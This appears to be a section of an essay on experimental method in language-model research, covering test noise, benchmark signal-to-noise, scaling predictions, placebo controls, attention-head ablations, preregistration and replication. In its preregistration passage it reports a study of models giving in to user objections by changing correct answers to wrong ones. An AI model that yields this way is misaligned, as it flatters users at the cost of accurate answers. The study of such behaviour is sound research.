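Suppose scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points between training runs and 5 points between tests of the same model. Testing one model ten times gives a standard error of 2.5 points, and testing it 100 times lowers this only to 2.1. Testing five models twice each, also ten tests in total, gives 1.8. Extra tests take much less compute than extra training runs, but they can't show whether a team was lucky with its one model. Repeating the training or the tests doesn't reveal a mistake that every run shares.

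### Choosing tests that separate methods

Some tests are too noisy, or too hard for small models, to show which method is better. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, propose checking this before relying on a test. They define

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

across a set of comparable models, and

noise = standard deviation of one model's scores / average score

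over its last few checkpoints. Dividing one by the other roughly compares the spread between models with the random movement of a single model near the end of training. If models range from 40% to 48% and a typical model moves by 1 point, the ratio is about 8.

Across the team's benchmarks, this signal-to-noise ratio had a 0.79 correlation with decision accuracy, the measure from DataDecide. Signal or noise alone predicted decision accuracy poorly. Measuring noise from one run's checkpoints takes little compute. In 20 models of 1B parameters, this checkpoint noise correlated strongly with the noise from different starting weights and data orders, so it helps to rank benchmarks. But it can't replace training with several seeds when a team wants to know whether a particular effect is real.

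Measuring the probability of the correct answer, instead of counting correct answers, raised the ratio for most tests. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, the ratio rose from 2.0 to 41.8, and decision accuracy between models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters rose from 68% to 95%. On GSM8K, decision accuracy rose from 46% to 77%, which seems to conflict with the DataDecide result that probabilities did not help on that test. The results probably differ because Heineman and colleagues apply the same measure to both model sizes. A small model's probabilities can predict a larger model's probabilities without predicting how many problems the larger model will solve.

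A high ratio also doesn't show that a test measures the right thing. Strict scoring separated Li's algorithms widely, but partly by answer format.

### Predicting a larger run before doing it

A team can test whether an effect shrinks or reverses with scale by measuring it at several small sizes, predicting it at a larger one, and then running the larger experiment. The prediction needs an error range. For example, if a method improves behaviour by 8 points at 1B parameters, 6 at 3B and 4 at 10B, a straight line through these results, with size on a logarithmic scale, predicts 2 points at 30B. If each measurement has a standard error of 1 point, the prediction's standard error is about 1.5, so the 95% interval runs from −1 to +5. At 100B the line predicts no effect, with an interval from about −4 to +4. These intervals assume that the trend stays straight.

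Gundlach and colleagues show why testing at several model sizes is better than testing at one. They compared the older LSTM design with the transformer, which is used in today's language models. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. A set of later refinements to the transformer gave roughly the same advantage throughout. An ablation at one size would not have distinguished the growing advantage from the steady one. However, their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, so their estimates for modern models rely on a very long extrapolation.

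A trend also depends on what stays fixed as the models grow. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained models of 9B, 32B and about 200B parameters with RLHF. With the size of the reward model fixed, the larger models gained less. RLHF may do less for large models, or large models may need a better reward model. A larger reward model helped the 9B model modestly, but separating the two explanations would require a factorial design that varies both sizes. The effects were also small. PPO with a 9B reward model raised the 9B model's average on five tests from 50.7% to 52.3%, and a trend in gains of that size is hard to measure without repeated runs.

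Khatri and colleagues made more precise predictions, but about longer training of one model rather than about larger models. They fitted the curve

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)^*B*)

where *C* is the computing used so far, *R*(*C*) the share of problems solved, *R*₀ the starting share and *A* the ceiling. The model makes half of its total gain by the point *M*, and a larger *B* makes the curve steeper around it. The team measured performance on 1,000 problems that it kept out of training, with 16 answers to each.

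For the longest run, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and continued training to 100,000. The fit predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and a later fit to the whole run gave 0.655. The close match is less impressive than the doubling suggests because, according to the fitted values (*M* = 10,909 and *B* = 1.70), the model had already made 93% of its gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98% by 100,000. Still, the choice of curve mattered, because a power law fitted to the same measurements predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem.

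The curves are most useful for comparing methods that improve at different speeds. With batches of 768 answers, the model had made 90% of its eventual gain by 8,000 GPU-hours, compared with only 37% for larger batches. But the larger batches had the higher ceiling (0.645 against 0.610), so a team that compared the two after a short run would have chosen the wrong one.

This approach takes a lot of computing. The whole project used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, and a team has to complete the longer run to learn whether its prediction was right. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning (2026)* reports curves that fit the observed data almost perfectly and accurately predict mathematics scores with up to twice the computing, but are less accurate for coding and planning. It also reports that most smaller projects stop training long before the ceiling becomes visible.

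Khatri and colleagues trained the larger Scout model, but they predicted its later progress from the early part of its own run, not from the 8B results. Their experiments therefore don't show how well an effect measured on one model size predicts the effect on another. They list that question as future work.

### Placebos and matched controls

A placebo control keeps everything about a treatment except the ingredient that supposedly makes it work. Experiments on Qwen models showed that random rewards can serve as a placebo in reinforcement learning. A team testing a new reward model could use a stricter control by shuffling its scores among the answers to each prompt. With GRPO, the updates would then use the same set of advantages, but randomly matched to answers. This requires one more training arm, with its own seeds.

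Placebos for text are harder to design. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models (2026)* describes an experiment on models that kept retrying a broken tool. Some received a supportive message, and others received the same words in random order. The design also crossed the message's content (technical or supportive) with its style (impersonal or first-person) to separate their effects. Similarly, a team could train one model on documents about well-behaved AIs and another on shuffled copies. But shuffling destroys grammar as well as meaning, so the second model might do worse because it trained on gibberish. Documents with the opposite content, like those in OpenAI's retest, avoid this problem.

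When researchers switch off parts of a trained network, the natural control is to switch off other parts at random. Huang did this in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads (the components that carry information between positions in a text). Huang used half of the examples of a simple copying task to choose the five heads that mattered most, and the other half to test them. With so many candidates, some heads could look important by chance, and testing on separate examples guards against this.

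Switching off the five chosen heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.412 on average. Huang compared this with 1,000 random sets of five heads, whose average effect was 0.029, and with 1,000 sets from the same layers, whose average effect was 0.051. None of the random sets had as large an effect as the chosen set. This is good evidence that the chosen heads matter more than most.

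Damaging a network can make it worse at everything, so to test whether the heads matter for copying in particular, Huang subtracted their effect on an arithmetic task from their effect on copying. The difference was larger than for most random sets of heads, but not convincingly so (*p* = 0.078). Huang had committed in advance to a single larger rerun, which gave weaker evidence still (*p* = 0.274). Without the arithmetic task, a reader might easily have concluded that these were copying heads.

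The arithmetic task also illustrates a floor effect. GPT-2 small got none of the sums right, so its accuracy could not fall further. It typically gave the correct answer a probability of about 1 in 1,700. If switching off some heads had cut this to 1 in 4,600, accuracy would still have been zero. On the copying task, accuracy was 99.5%, and a large loss of confidence could have left nearly every answer unchanged. Huang used log-probabilities because they would show the change in both situations.

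Even with these controls, a network ablation can't substitute for a recipe ablation. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures (2026)* notes that removing a part after training is not equivalent to training a model without it, because that model could learn to compensate.

### Checks by other people

Testing several model families guards against a result that depends on one developer's data, as the gains from random rewards largely did. But success in a few families is limited evidence that a method works generally, since a method that fails in half of all families would still succeed in all three families tested one time in eight. Models within a family may also not be independent tests. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) tested five Qwen models and three Llama models. They note that the Qwen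 models were pretrained separately, while the two smaller Llama models derive from the 8B one, so the Llama results are closer to one test than three.

Their study also shows how preregistration keeps researchers from quietly replacing a failed prediction with one that fits the data. Before testing how models respond when a user objects to an answer, they published six hypotheses, the thresholds for judging them and the order of the experiments. One hypothesis, that objections would lead models of every size to change more correct answers to wrong ones than the reverse, was false. The ratio of harmful to helpful changes fell from 5.0 in the smallest Qwen model to 0.7 in the largest, and from 3.6 to 1.0 across the Llama models.

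They had also set a rule to use a faster, less precise numerical format only if it gave at least 95% of conversations the same label as full precision did. Two formats reached only 88% and 90%, so they ran everything at full precision.

Preregistration takes little effort but doesn't prevent a researcher from overinterpreting the results. In the 7B Qwen model, Aamir and Bin Adil found a pattern in the internal signals that distinguished giving in from holding firm. Removing it lowered the rate of switching to a wrong answer by 4.8 points. In a 1.5B model, where the pattern had failed their quality threshold, removal lowered the rate by 2.1 points, with a 95% interval that included zero. They conclude that only a strong pattern affects behaviour. But the two reductions differ by 2.7 points, about one standard error, so the data don't show that removal affects the two models differently. The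 frozen write-ups in Anthropic's automated searches had a similar limit.

Other people can check a result only if they have the necessary materials. According to Michaelov and colleagues, how open a model must be depends on the kind of inference researchers want to make. A closed chatbot is enough to prove that something can happen. In practice, a reliable comparison of two models requires open weights, because Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that guarantees continued access to old versions of a closed model. Explaining what happens inside a model may also require its training data or code.

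Recipe ablations are harder to replicate. With open weights, an outside team can repeat SFT or reinforcement learning from the same starting point, but changing the pretraining text requires that text, the training code and a great deal of computing. Releasing code is much easier and can reveal just as much. Chandna and colleagues ran the original team's program and discovered that most of the story text was missing.

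Large laboratories can help by reporting what happens when they try published methods at scale. Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, tested several methods in their own code. GSPO, a relative of GRPO, worked poorly on their 8B model with the published clipping range but well with one at least ten times as wide. On Scout, GSPO training repeatedly collapsed, and they could not find a bug that explained it. A recipe based on DeepSeek's version of GRPO became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, a point most academic groups could not have trained long enough to reach.

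Such reports have their own confounds. Khatri and colleagues had to change how another method, DAPO, fills its batches because the original procedure was slow in their code, and they gave DAPO a larger batch to compensate. They were also comparing these methods with their own recipe, and a team naturally knows best how to tune its own recipe. A failure in one laboratory's code is a reason to test a method again, with its developers if possible, rather than proof that it doesn't work.

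### Matching the claim to the evidence

Huang ranks claims about network components on a scale from correlation to a full account of what a component does. Claims about training recipes need a similar scale, but evidence about why a method works is largely separate from evidence about where it works, so a team can have plenty of one and none of the other.

| What a team may write | Evidence it needs |
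|---|---|
| "This can happen." | One sound example |
| "These two models differ." | Repeated tests of both on the same system |
| "The change made the difference here." | Several training runs with and without it, fair tuning, and no other difference between them |
| "It worked because of this ingredient." | A control that removes only the ingredient and loses the effect |
| "It works in models of this kind." | The same result in several separately pretrained families, on tests that played no part in developing the method |
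| "It will help a larger model by about this much." | A prediction from smaller models, published in advance, and larger runs that matched it |
| "It works in the models people use." | A comparison with and without the change in a full production pipeline |
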